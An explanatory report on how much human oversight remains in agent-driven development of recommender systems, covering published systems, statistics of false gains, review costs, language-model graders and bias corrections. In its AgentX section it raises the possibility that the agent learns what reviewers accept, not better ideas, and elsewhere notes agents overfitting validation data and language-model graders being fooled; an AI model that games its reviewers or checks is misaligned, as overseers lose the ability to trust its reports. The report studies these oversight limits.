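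People still make some of the decisions, and accounts of four systems are detailed enough to show which. One system is from YouTube, two are from Meta and one is from the Chinese video app Kuaishou.

### YouTube's self-evolving system

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube in which an engineer gives a research idea to an offline agent that works with logged data. The agent runs every five minutes to propose changes to the model, train the changed versions on the latest day's data, or score them. It reads a shared journal of earlier trials, so it can build on successes and avoid directions that failed in live tests. Once a day, an online agent ranks the candidates, gives the best ones a share of live traffic, collects their results and ends the unpromising tests. An engineer then reviews the metrics. The system needs no human approval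 between the idea and this review, even to show a new model to users.

The offline agent has three specialised versions. One changes the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model during training. Another changes the structure of the neural network. The third rewrites the reward, the formula that defines success by turning logged behaviour into the score the model learns to predict.

To write a new reward, the agent searches the logs for patterns. In one example from the paper, it finds that videos people share also have longer watch times. It then writes a formula that uses the pattern, trains a model on it, and checks how closely the model's predictions match actual long watches. The agent can't judge rewards by comparing prediction errors, because a new reward changes what the model has to predict. A model that predicts only clicks will have a lower error than one that also predicts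 satisfaction, because clicks alone are easier to predict.

This method can carry bias from the log into the reward. Suppose videos get more shares and longer viewing simply because they are in the top slot. Sharing and watch time would then be correlated in the logs even if sharing were no indication of quality. A reward for sharing would push those videos up again, and the correlation would be even stronger in the next log. The live test would show whether the new reward raised YouTube's main business metrics, but not why.

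The agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, while engineers run 1 to 10. An experiment takes one to ten hours of an engineer's time when done by hand and, according to Wang and colleagues, none when the agents do it. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months, or roughly $8 per experiment at 100 a week. That excludes the computing power for training, which costs the same per model either way. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the previous six months' manual launches on a YouTube-wide metric, and 73% on a metric for the part of the site concerned.

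### Meta's systems for advertising models

Meta's Ranking Engineer Agent requires human approval earlier. An engineer works with the agent on a detailed experiment plan, drawing on a database of past experiments and on recent research. The agent estimates the computing power the plan will need, and the engineer confirms the plan and budget. Engineers also use a checklist to decide what the agent may access.

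The agent then tests the ideas separately, combines the promising ones and uses the rest of the budget on the best candidates. It shuts down while a model trains and resumes when the results arrive. It handles routine failures itself and pauses or stops runs that reach the budget limit. Engineers check in periodically and give final approval.

With this agent, three engineers delivered launch proposals for eight models, work that would previously have taken two engineers per model, or sixteen in all. Early users produced five proposals in the time one used to take. Unless Meta adds reviewers, each proposal will get about a fifth of the reviewing time it had before.

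Another Meta system, A-MLE, has the most human checkpoints of the four. Gao, Sunkara and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking*, write that an engineer can approve, change or stop the work at every boundary between stages. The paper lists what the engineer does at four of them:

- **After the agent proposes hypotheses,** the engineer approves one or substitutes another.
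- **After it plans the experiments,** the engineer confirms which ones to run and how much computing to use.
- **After the runs finish,** the engineer confirms the results and the statistical analysis.
- **After it writes a launch proposal,** the engineer revises the text and sends it to Meta's usual review.

These checkpoints limit how far a mistake can spread. For instance, if the agent uses a function that does not exist, an engineer has a chance to notice before the training run uses computing time. The engineers also see results broken down by user and advertisement segment, which can reveal a loss for one group even when the average improves. However, all the improvements in the paper come from offline tests, so they do not show how the models would change what users see.

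### AgentX at Kuaishou

Lao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentX*, followed three copies of their system for three weeks on Kuaishou's main feed and its local services business. They counted what survived each stage:

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Ideas | 374 |
| Ideas that passed review | 106 |
| Changes coded and put into live tests | 100 |
| Changes that qualified for full release | 10 |

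A brainstorming agent produces ideas from past experiments, knowledge of the code, data analysis and recent papers. Another agent checks them and shortlists at most two per round, and a person may then approve, revise, defer or reject each one. A coding agent writes the approved change, which must be off by default. The agents cannot create A/B tests, so a person does that and must also authorise the gradual release of new settings.

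An evaluation agent reads the live results and recommends keeping the change, discarding it or extending the test. It uses guardrail metrics, which must not worsen beyond a set limit if a change is to go live. The system blocks a change that severely worsens these metrics. If the damage is moderate, a person reviews the change and can approve it if the gain is large enough. The system also weighs several business goals in a combined score, so a change can launch even if one metric falls.

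Each copy of AgentX ran about 12 experiments at once and produced 1.1 launchable changes a week, while an engineer ran 1.5 and produced 0.08. But only 2.7% of AgentX's ideas led to a launchable change, compared with 5.1% of engineers' ideas. Its successes also had smaller effects. The eight on the main feed raised time spent in the app by 0.561% in total, or about 0.07% each, while the engineers' figures work out to about 0.2% per launch.

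The share of ideas that passed review rose from 15% to 45% over the three weeks. Lao and colleagues attribute this to the system's accumulated skills and its record of past mistakes. The ideas may have improved, but a system that records why ideas failed can also learn what its reviewers accept, and either would raise the pass rate.

### Systems designed to run without people

*EvoRec* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes "human-free operation" an explicit goal for a system at Alibaba's international business. A research agent proposes a change, a coding agent carries it out, and a third agent turns past results into written advice every five rounds. A coordinating agent stops the process after 50 rounds, after ten rounds without improvement, or when a score reaches its target. The paper describes no step where a person must approve a change and no guardrail metric.

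EvoRec's developers tested its finished model live for seven days, with 20% of users in each group. Advertising revenue rose by 1.85% and the click rate by 1.02%, both statistically significant increases. Because it was a single test of one model, it is a reasonable check against luck in the 50 offline rounds. But seven days leave little time for a bias to build up through retraining, and neither revenue nor clicks would show whether the system had concentrated exposure on fewer products.

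People may still have to review a system's work even when it is said to need no people. *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that its system for Google Discover, a personalised content feed, "no longer requires human effort", but the engineers who use it must review each A/B test before it starts.

*AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could improve six existing recommenders on their own. Each run lasted 12 hours, and the agents never saw the correct answers for the final test data. Across seven combinations of a language model and the software that runs it, the average gain was 16.1%. Nearly all the combinations improved five of the six recommenders. The sixth, IntSR, handles both search and recommendation, and five of the seven combinations made it worse.

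Checking against the hidden answers revealed the failure, but its cause is uncertain. Tian and colleagues suggest one possible cause is overfitting to the validation data, which the agents used to judge their own progress. The evidence for this is mixed. Two of the three combinations whose progress the paper plots barely improved on the original even on the validation data, and failed runs seemed to struggle to balance search against recommendation.

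In the same study, 91.7% of 4,425 experiments were engineering adjustments, mainly combining several models or tuning settings. When the researchers supplied ideas from published papers and competition winners, one combination scored 14.23% higher on average than it had without them. A person who supplies the first idea, as at YouTube, may therefore improve the results considerably, but doing so does not check the final model.

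### What the human gates test

| System | What people decide | Main evidence they have |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | The first idea, and what to do with the final results | Live metrics |
| Ranking Engineer Agent | Plan, computing budget, access and final approval | The plan, its estimated cost and the experiment results |
| A-MLE | Whether to continue, change or stop at each stage | Offline gains, their statistical significance and results by segment |
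| AgentX | Which ideas to code, when to test and release, and exceptions to guardrails | Shortlisted ideas, live metrics and guardrail warnings |
| EvoRec | No gate described | Offline scores, then one live test |

When reviewers approve a compute budget, they judge whether an experiment is worth the compute, and when they approve an idea, they judge whether it is sensible before anyone knows what it will do to the feed. They can assess the effect of a change only at the later gates, where they depend on the metrics that the system reports.

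A-MLE's main gate tests whether an offline gain over a rolling baseline, the latest version of the model, is statistically significant. A significant gain is unlikely to be luck, but it can still come from a better match to a biased log, because the test compares the gain with random variation and doesn't check whether the data represent what users want.

To judge the reviewers, one would want to know what share of real faults they find, but none of the four accounts reports how often they caught a biased or overfitted change. Gao and colleagues write that A-MLE's proposals passed review at a "much higher rate" than those from earlier ways of working, but give no percentage. They also report results for each technique only in broad terms. Proposals based on self-supervised pretraining, for example, were tried on "many" models, meaning eight or more, and passed on a "majority". Even exact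 acceptance rates would not show how many faults reviewers miss, because a reviewer who approves nine proposals out of ten may have seen nine good ones or missed several bad ones.

AgentX comes closest, with a breakdown of why 268 ideas failed its review. In 64.7% of cases, the setting that the idea needed to change was in use by another experiment or otherwise unavailable. Only 1.2%, or about three ideas, failed because of a weak hypothesis, a risk to a guardrail or a likely lack of effect. That figure probably understates such problems, because AgentX checked the categories in a fixed order and counted each idea only under the first that applied. An idea that needed an unavailable setting and also threatened a guardrail counted only as a conflict over settings. The breakdown also combines the machine's rejections with the reviewers', and it covers ideas before anyone had tested them.

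The paper's clearest example of a caught error came from an automatic check. An agent added a component to a ranking model, and the model's accuracy score rose by 0.0003. A reviewer who saw only that score could easily have credited the component. But the agent had to state beforehand what the component should do during training, and the training log showed that the component had been almost inactive, so the system did not record the gain as a success. After a one-line repair, the component worked as intended and the gain was 0.0022.

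### A hundred tests a week

Faster development also produces more false gains, which are improvements that appear only by chance. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a change with no effect has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain and a 2.5% chance of showing a significant loss. A company that tests 100 such changes a week should expect 2.5 false gains a week, compared with about 0.1 if it tests five.

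| Changes tested per week, none with any effect | 5 | 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected false gains per week | 0.125 | 2.5 |
| Chance of at least one false gain in a week | 12% | 92% |
| Expected false gains per year | 6.5 | 130 |

The chance of at least one error of any kind is even higher, because it includes false losses. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) puts this chance at more than 64% for 20 tests and more than 99% for 100.

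Real development teams find some changes that work. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) cites an analysis of nearly 5,000 effects from the testing company Optimizely. The analysis estimated that about 70% of the effects were zero and that 18% to 25% of the significant results were false positives.

Suppose 70 of a week's 100 changes do nothing, 30 are real improvements, and the tests detect 40% of the real ones. On average, the company will see 12 true gains and 1.75 false ones, so 13% of its apparent gains are false. The share would be the same with only ten changes of the same quality, so more testing alone increases the number of false gains but not their share. If the extra ideas are weaker and 90 of the 100 changes do nothing, the company will see an average of 4 true gains and 2.25 false ones, and the false share rises to 36%.

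AgentX's lower success rate per idea suggests the second case, although many of its ideas failed for practical reasons before any test. Its ten launchable changes came from 100 live tests. If none of the 100 changes had any effect, two-sided tests at the 5% level would have produced about 2.5 false gains, so most of the ten are probably real, but one or two might not be.

False gains can also accumulate when each apparent winner becomes the standard for the next test. Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026) call this the "KEEP ratchet" in *AutoLR*. Their system develops recommenders for a gaming community app owned by the Chinese company NetEase and completed 1,586 evaluations in several months. Routine rounds cost 3 to 4 yuan (about 50 US cents) each in model fees after the developers moved them to cheaper language models. Engineers choose which candidates enter live tests, and people decide on full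 release in a launch review, but the system decides which offline winners to build on.

Suppose 100 versions of a model are equally good, but each measured score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. If the system keeps every version that beats the highest score so far, the highest score will rise by about 0.25 points on average, which will look like steady progress. Later versions will have to beat a lucky score, so the system may reject real improvements.

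### Do live tests, reruns and guardrails solve the problem?

The developers answer this concern by requiring an offline gain to pass several checks before it reaches all users. It must hold up in a live test, in reruns where the results vary, and against guardrails, each of which removes different errors.

Live tests are good at exposing offline gains that do not carry over to real use. In a separate AgentX study of new model designs, 104 experiments beat a simplified version of Kuaishou's ranker on public datasets. The team sent 22 of them to live tests, where five had positive results and two became launchable. A reviewer relying on the offline scores would have had reason to approve many changes with no measurable benefit. But luck also affects live tests, so the calculation of 2.5 false gains applies to them as much as to offline tests.

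Reruns can remove nearly all of that luck. If the company repeats each apparent success with a fresh random group of users, a change with no effect has a 2.5% chance of passing again, so the expected number of false gains falls from 2.5 a week to about 0.06. A-MLE's automatic reruns are more limited, because they begin only when results vary by more than a set amount. Gao and colleagues added them after the agent promoted candidates based on a single training run, and report that the problem became much less common. Retraining on the same log reduces the effect of a lucky run but does not correct any bias in the log.

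Guardrails are much less effective against false gains. Schultzberg, who works on Spotify's testing platform, separates success metrics, at least one of which must improve, from guardrails, all of which must hold. Adding guardrails cannot make a false launch more likely, but it does not correct the false gain on a success metric that starts the error. A change that does nothing will usually pass the guardrails because it does no harm. If a company has ten independent guardrails, and each wrongly blocks 2.5% of harmless changes, together they would block about 22% of the useless changes and the same share of the useful ones.

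Schultzberg recommends a stricter threshold when an experiment has several success metrics. With two metrics, each would have to pass at 2.5% instead of 5%. This keeps the error rate for each experiment at 5% or less, but a company that runs 100 such experiments can still expect up to 2.5 false gains.

How a system enforces its guardrails also matters. The YouTube paper's example is a written instruction to the online agent to keep one metric from rising by more than 1%. In NetEase's system, ordinary code applies the limits and rejects any candidate that breaks one, however high its main score. A language model may not follow an instruction correctly, so a reviewer has more reason to trust that the limit held in NetEase's system.

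YouTube's published results are strong evidence that its gains are not mainly due to luck. The new reward raised the metric for its part of the site by 0.17%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13% to 0.22%. Even thousands of useless changes would be extremely unlikely to produce an effect that large relative to its uncertainty. Some of the site-wide results are less certain. One gain of 0.05% had an interval from 0.01% to 0.08%, and about one useless change in 400 would show a gain that strong by chance. At 100 live tests a week, that would happen roughly once a month.

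The developers' reply is therefore fairly convincing about luck, provided that they repeat tests whose results are close, but much weaker about bias and poor proxy metrics. If a change raises watch time by concentrating exposure on fewer videos, the gain is real and will appear however often the test is repeated. A guardrail will stop the change only if someone has chosen to measure concentration and set a limit. Wang and colleagues do not name YouTube's main metrics, so outsiders cannot tell how far those metrics reflect satisfaction as well as engagement.

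One of AgentX's successes shows what a person might still find. The system proposed ranking videos partly by what people do after watching, such as sharing, saving or replaying. In the first live test, watch time rose slightly and several measures of variety fell slightly. The evaluation agent concluded that the signal was too noisy, and the paper notes that low-quality viral videos or bait can also score highly on it. The second version added what the paper calls a quality gate. It raised watch time by 0.071% and stayed within the user-experience guardrails, so the change went to launch review.

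The formula for that gate is max(*P* − τ, 0), where *P* is the score for behaviour after watching and τ is a threshold. If τ is 0.5, a bait video with a score of 0.9 gets a boost based on 0.4, while a good but quieter video with a score of 0.4 gets none. The gate removes weak signals but lets through poor videos with strong ones. Another part of the new version, a base score built around watch time, may hold back bait that people soon abandon, but not bait they watch to the end. A reviewer could spot this weakness by reading the formula, but not from the watch time result. A reviewer would also need to see the second version's effect on variety, which the paper does not report.

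## What does human review cost, and what can automatic methods do instead?

An engineer needs time to find a weakness by reading a reward formula, and every other kind of human review also takes someone's time. No operator has enough staff time to check everything, so each must choose what people will review and what to leave to software.

### How much can people check?

Suppose a video service receives one million new videos a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, which is enough time to read the title and look at the thumbnail but not to watch a ten-minute video. Checking them all would take about 8,300 hours a day, or about 1,040 eight-hour shifts.

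A random sample of 1,000 items takes one person about eight hours. Suppose a fault affects one item in 2,000. The chance that a sample of *n* items contains at least one faulty item is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^*n*,

which is 39% for 1,000 items. On three days out of five, the reviewer would not come across the fault at all. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 6,000 items, or 50 hours of work. The reviewer also has to recognise the fault. With a detection rate of 50%, the chance that a day's sample reveals it falls from 39% to 22%.

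The sample size needed depends on how rare the fault is and hardly at all on the size of the catalogue, so 6,000 items would also be enough for a catalogue of a billion. But a fault that affects one item in 100,000 requires about 300,000 checks, or 2,500 hours of review.

### When does a check pay for itself?

Review pays when

chance of a fault × detection rate × loss avoided > cost of labour + cost of delay.

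Suppose a reviewer earns $24 an hour, so a 30-second check costs $0.20, and holding the item back costs another $0.05 in lost views. If one item in 2,000 is faulty and reviewers catch 80% of faults, the check is worth its cost only if catching a fault saves more than 0.25/(0.0005 × 0.8), or $625. A poor film suggestion doesn't cost anyone that much, but a fraudulent advertisement might.

Human review prevents only the harm that has not happened yet. If a post gets 90% of its views before a reviewer reaches it, removing it prevents a tenth of the harm. An operator should also count the harm done when reviewers wrongly block good items.

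With enough staff for 1,000 checks a day, the operator could pick items at random, by expected reach, or by the model's uncertainty. The table applies the rule to each method, using invented figures and the same 80% detection rate.

| How the operator picks items | Chance of a fault | Loss avoided per fault caught | Expected saving per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 in 2,000 | $50 | $0.02 |
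| Largest expected reach | 1 in 2,000 | $5,000 | $2.00 |
| Greatest model uncertainty | 1 in 50 | $50 | $0.80 |

At $0.25 a check, selecting items at random loses money, while the other methods save more than they cost. Selecting by reach saves the most here because a fault in a popular item costs 100 times as much as an average fault. If it cost only 20 times as much, selecting by reach would save $0.40 per check, and selecting by uncertainty would save more.

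However, selecting items by reach does little about exposure bias, because the system decides which items reach many people, and an item it has wrongly buried will never come up for review. Selecting by uncertainty fails when the model is confident and wrong. For example, a news ranker trained on a log without clicks on local stories may give all of them low scores with little uncertainty. Of the three methods, only random checks give a fair estimate of what the others miss, which is a reason to keep some of them even if they cost more than they save. A hundred random checks a day would total 6,000 in two months, enough for a 95% chance of including at least one case of the one-in-2,000 fault.

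According to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025), Meta uses language models to screen out some posts that it is "highly confident" do not break its rules, so that human reviewers can concentrate on posts more likely to break them.

The calculation is different for a launch review because one decision affects every user. Suppose a review takes five hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour and delays a change worth $2,000 a day by one day, for a total cost of $2,500. If 5% of changes have a serious fault and reviewers catch half of those faults, the review is worth its cost when a fault would cost more than $100,000. Delay accounts for four-fifths of the review's cost in this example, so an operator whose AI agents can test changes cheaply may care more about speeding up reviews than about spending less on reviewers' time.

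### An editor against an algorithm

*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reports a field experiment that compared the clicks an editor and an algorithm generated on a German news site. The site had more than 20 million visitors a month and earned most of its money from advertising. Between December 2017 and May 2018, it randomly assigned each session to one of two homepages. On one, an editor set the order of the articles, which was the same for every reader. The other kept the same first three articles, but an algorithm chose the fourth.

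The algorithm chose from about 80 articles that editors had picked for the homepage. It estimated how likely the reader was to click on each category of article, using the reader's past clicks and what other readers were clicking on at the time. It showed an article from the category with the highest estimate. The chosen article typically moved up ten places.

Across all sessions, the fourth slot got 1.1% fewer clicks when the algorithm filled it than when the editor did. But many people visited only once, and the algorithm had no personal data on them. When the researchers compared the same reader's sessions on the two homepages, the algorithm got about 4% more clicks than the editor. People with a single session don't affect that comparison. Results also depended on how much data the algorithm had and on the day's news.

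| Situation | Result for the fourth slot |
|---|---|
| Reader with no more than 3 past visits | The editor got more clicks |
| Reader with about 5 past visits | The algorithm began to pull ahead |
| Reader with 50 past visits | The algorithm got 18.5% more clicks, and further visits added little |
| Surprising political or sports news | The editor did better |
| Six days when a bug cut off new personal data | The algorithm got 11% fewer clicks |

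The surprising news included gold medals at the Winter Olympics and developments in the talks to form a German government. Editors could recognise that such stories were important before the system had many clicks to learn from.

The bug arose because someone had written the year 2017 into the code, so the system loaded no new personal data after New Year. Nobody noticed for six days. The editor's version was unaffected and kept running alongside the algorithm, so the researchers could later measure the damage.

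In *The Editor and the Algorithm* (2024), the journal version of their paper, Peukert, Sen and Claussen calculate that the best combination of editor and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13%. They suggest going back to human selection where the algorithm lacks personal data. More experienced editors did better than less experienced ones, according to *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (2023), a summary from Carnegie Mellon University. An operator that replaces its senior editors with cheaper staff may therefore lose some of the benefit of keeping people involved.

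The 2021 version includes an estimate of what full automation would earn. The site had about 120 million clicks a month, so a 3.75% increase would add 4.5 million. If readers clicked on 0.35% of the advertisements they saw, two advertisements per page would produce 31,500 more advertising clicks. At $0.58 each, those clicks would bring in about $18,270 a month, while a data scientist would cost roughly $7,200. A site would break even at about 47.5 million clicks a month.

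This estimate is probably too favourable to automation. It applies the 3.75% gain to all of the site's clicks, including those of one-time visitors, for whom the editor did better. It also extends the result for the fourth slot to the whole page. Editors still chose the 80 articles, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen without editors.

The estimate also leaves out the value of any change in what people read. Claussen and colleagues measured how concentrated each person's reading was by squaring the share of clicks in each category, adding the squares and multiplying by 10,000. Someone who reads 80% politics and 20% sport scores 6,800, and someone who reads 90% and 10% scores 8,200. For clicks on the fourth slot, the score was 6% higher under the algorithm. The difference grew as people returned to the site and was larger for those whose reading was already narrow.

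This is stronger evidence of narrowing than the simulations provide, because it comes from a randomised experiment with real readers. Its scope is small, since the fourth slot gets about 3% of the site's clicks. It also shows the weakness of judging editors by clicks, because the algorithm succeeded with regular readers on that measure and the narrowing was found only by looking for it separately.

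### Meta's automated risk review

Meta staff used to review new features and algorithm changes before launch for risks, including risks to privacy and to children. In May 2025, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews.

Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what to do about them. Before launch, the team itself confirms that it has met the requirements. People no longer review projects by default, but they may still review one if, for example, it involves new risks or the team wants more advice.

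Meta disputed parts of this account. It told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results, although the documents showed that it was considering automation for sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, later said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta", according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. He said that the software applies rules people have written in advance, such as rules on when a product must delete data, and that it sends flagged problems and anything the rules don't cover to a person. But he confirmed that there would be a questionnaire and an instant decision.

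Both accounts describe people moving from "in the loop", where they approved each launch, to "over the loop", where they write the rules. That can work well for data deletion, because people can decide the right answer beforehand. It is less suitable for a ranking change that shifts exposure over several rounds of retraining, because the team filling in the questionnaire may not know about the effect and so can't report it.

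The team also has an incentive not to review its own product too closely, because Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, was more favourable to automation. She argued that people can do only so much, so moving quickly without losing quality would require more AI, but that people still needed to check the automated systems.

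The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025) reports that Meta dismissed more than 100 people from its risk team in October 2025, and that most of them had reviewed projects. By March 2026, AI was doing the first review in most cases, while experts checked its work and concentrated on new or difficult problems. Protti (2026), who runs the review programme, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year and wants manual work to be "the fallback — not the default". Protti also says the programme finds problems faster and more accurately, but gives no error rates for people or software, so nobody outside Meta can put a detection rate into the decision rule.

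European users may see less change. An internal announcement said that decisions about products and data in the EU would stay with Meta's Irish headquarters.

### Fewer people to review posts

Meta has also been automating item review. In March 2026 it was preparing to use fewer outside moderators, as Bloomberg reported in *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June, language models had taken over about half of the requests that would have gone to human reviewers that year. Human review could fall by more than 90% for some kinds of content, and Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year. These figures come from people who spoke to the *Financial Times*, whose report the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026).

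Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes this statement alongside complaints from employees, who told *The Guardian* that the systems often remove posts they should leave up. The employees also said the problem was worst outside English and that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026).

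Both claims could be true. Suppose reviewers make 1,000 decisions, 900 of them about posts in English, and get 10% wrong in every language, for a total of 100 mistakes. If an automatic system making the same decisions gets 7% wrong in English and 24% wrong in other languages, it makes 63 + 24 = 87 mistakes. That is 13% fewer overall, but its error rate outside English is more than twice the reviewers'. Meta would have to publish error rates by language to show whether this has happened.

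The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's services in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The increase could reflect more mistakes, more real violations or more people reporting to the group.

### Language models as raters

Language models can also do the work of human raters. Pinterest uses them to grade results in A/B tests of its search engine because human grading is expensive and slow. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest*, Wang, Whitworth and colleagues (2025) trained language models to grade results and checked their grades against people's. They concluded that the models were reliable enough for experiments. With more grades and better sampling, they could also detect much smaller differences between versions of the search engine.

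Suppose a grade from a person costs $0.20 and one from a model costs $0.002. For $200, the operator can buy 1,000 human grades or 100,000 model grades. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of grades, so the operator can detect a difference one-tenth the size with the larger set. But collecting more grades does not reduce errors that all go in the same direction, so if the model overrates sensational headlines, their average grade will still be too high.

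Researchers often measure how well two raters agree with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of items on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two raters agree on 80% of items. If each calls half the items relevant, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.6. If each calls 90% relevant, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is slightly below zero, even though they still agree on 80%.

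*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) compares the cost of different models with how well they agree with human relevance judgements from NIST, the American standards agency. Most of the highly capable models agreed with people about as well as people agree with one another, while cheap, small models usually did worse. The comparison is approximate because the figures for agreement between people came from other test collections. The models, which include GPT-4, are now old, so the same quality may cost less today.

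The result does not hold for every task. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), two people and two language models rated 280 papers for relevance. The people agreed only modestly with each other (kappa 0.31), and agreement between a person and a model was even lower (−0.008 and 0.172). People and models shared only 20% of their top-rated papers. The models also used a narrower range of ratings, which made it harder to tell good papers from very good ones. This was a small test on academic papers, and a specialised model like Pinterest's might do better on its own task.

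A model can agree with people on most results and still rank the worse recommender higher. Suppose people mark 520 of 1,000 results from system A as relevant and 500 of 1,000 from system B. A model agrees with them on 95% of the results from each, but it rejects 50 relevant results from A and accepts 50 irrelevant ones from B. It therefore counts 470 relevant results for A and 550 for B, and ranks B higher. A model can also put the systems in the right order while seldom matching people's grades, for example if it grades every result one grade too high. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) reports both kinds of mismatch in tests of conversational search.

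An operator who uses a language model to grade recommendations should check whether it ranks competing systems in the same order as human raters, as well as how often their grades match. *RAGEAR* (2026) describes a cautious use of model grading for a course recommender. Twenty people assessed 60 sets of recommendations, with two assessments per set. Their judgements agreed strongly with a language model's, so the researchers used the model to grade results for all 152 queries. They still treated its grades as a proxy, not a replacement for a large study with students or academic advisers.

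Language models can be fooled into calling a document relevant, as the title of the 2025 cost comparison states, and this becomes a problem once sellers or creators know that a model does the grading. For example, a seller could write a product page to get a high grade from the model without making the product any more useful. Having people periodically grade a random sample would help reveal this, and would cost far less than grading everything by hand.

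### Correcting the clicks

Engineers can also correct some biases in the log without asking anyone to judge an item. One method divides each click by the chance that the user saw the item. Suppose two articles would each get 100 clicks if all 1,000 readers saw them. Each reader has a 0.8 chance of seeing the first and a 0.2 chance of seeing the second, so the log contains about 80 clicks on the first and 20 on the second. Dividing by those chances gives 100 for both articles (80/0.8 and 20/0.2).

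Let *c* be the chance that a reader clicks on an item after seeing it, and *p* the chance that the reader sees it. The log records a click with probability *p* × *c*. If each click counts as 1/*p*, the expected total for that reader is *p* × *c*/*p* = *c*, so the weighting corrects for any level of exposure above zero.

The correction is right on average but can be far off in a single run. In the example, chance would typically move the first article's corrected total by about 11 clicks and the second's by about 22. A click on an item with a 1% chance of being seen counts as 100 clicks, so a few accidental clicks can distort the model. Engineers can cap the weights, for example at 10, but this brings back some of the bias against rarely shown items.

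The chances may also be wrong. An item at the bottom of a page counts as shown even if nobody scrolls to it, so engineers have to estimate how many people saw it. If they put the second article's chance at 0.1 instead of 0.2, its 20 clicks count as 200 instead of 100. Weighting also can't help an item that the system never shows, because it has no clicks to divide.

### Exploration and limits on exposure

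To learn about items it would not normally show, a system has to show some of them. In random exploration, the operator sets aside part of its traffic for items chosen at random. Suppose a news site makes 10 million recommendations a day and uses 1% of them this way. If people click on 2% of the random articles and 10% of the usual ones, the site loses 0.8% of its clicks. AgentX's eight successful changes together increased time spent on Kuaishou's main feed by a smaller percentage than that. A team rewarded for short-term engagement would therefore have a strong reason to cut exploration first.

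The 1% provides 100,000 random impressions a day, or one for each article in an archive of 100,000. Estimating a 10% click rate to within about three percentage points takes roughly 100 impressions per article, so the site would need 100 days, by which time most of the news would be stale. If it explored only the day's 1,000 new articles, it could reach the same precision in a day but would learn nothing about the rest of the archive. Random impressions are useful for measuring bias as well as correcting it.

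An operator can instead set limits on exposure, such as a minimum share for new items or small sellers. In the earlier example of two equally good articles, the squaring rule gave the lucky one 93% of impressions by day four. If the system guaranteed each article at least 30%, the split would stop at 70 to 30. The guarantee limits the lead but doesn't correct the system's mistaken estimate that one article is better. Ranking by clicks per impression would correct it, provided both articles kept getting enough impressions.

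A guarantee also reduces total clicks when the items really do differ. Suppose the second article gets clicks from 4% of people instead of 10%. Giving it 300 of the day's 1,000 impressions produces 82 clicks, compared with 100 if the better article got every impression. The site might accept this to keep small publishers in business, but it can't determine from any log whether doing so is worth losing 18 clicks a day.

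### Do the corrections last?

Most studies do not test whether these methods keep working after the model retrains. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) cites a survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods offline without updating the model. A correction that performs well on a fixed log may fail once the recommendations it produces affect the next log.

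Stoecker and colleagues searched for studies that tested a correction in repeated simulations or with live users. They started with 347 records and ended with 24 studies, 22 of them about recommenders. A language model helped with the first screening, and people made the final selection. The model selected 158 records from the largest database, 93 of which were also among the 150 that the researchers had chosen themselves from all their sources.

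The review classes a study as measuring performance if it used a measure such as clicks or accuracy, and as measuring fairness if it used one such as the Gini coefficient or the position of the first female artist in a music list. Counting the entries in its table of studies gives these totals:

| Type of test | Performance only | Fairness only | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 6 | 3 | 5 | 14 |
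| Live A/B test only | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Simulation and live test | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **13** | **4** | **7** | **24** |

According to the review's abstract, six studies measured both, but the main text gives 29%, which is seven of 24, and the table of studies supports seven. The abstract may leave out one of the seven, which concerns loans, healthcare and policing, but the paper does not explain the difference.

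There is little evidence from real users on either performance or unfair exposure. Seven of the ten studies with live tests reported only performance, so their results cannot show whether a correction reduced unfair exposure. Only two live-tested methods have results for both, one in product search and one in film or video recommendation. The film or video method used reweighting. Four other studies in the review also used reweighting, but only one of them had a live test.

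Exploration also has some support from live tests, including Guo and colleagues' 2020 study of advertising and Su and colleagues' 2024 study of a general recommender. Both studies measured only performance. The evidence on constraints is more discouraging. The only study the review classes as using them is a simulation of a social network by Akpinar and colleagues (2022). According to Stoecker and colleagues, it showed that corrections that work at first can fail in the long run. A person who approved such a correction based on its early results could therefore be wrong despite having good evidence.

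### What people still have to decide

Even when software selects the items, grades them and corrects the log, somebody has to set its targets and limits.

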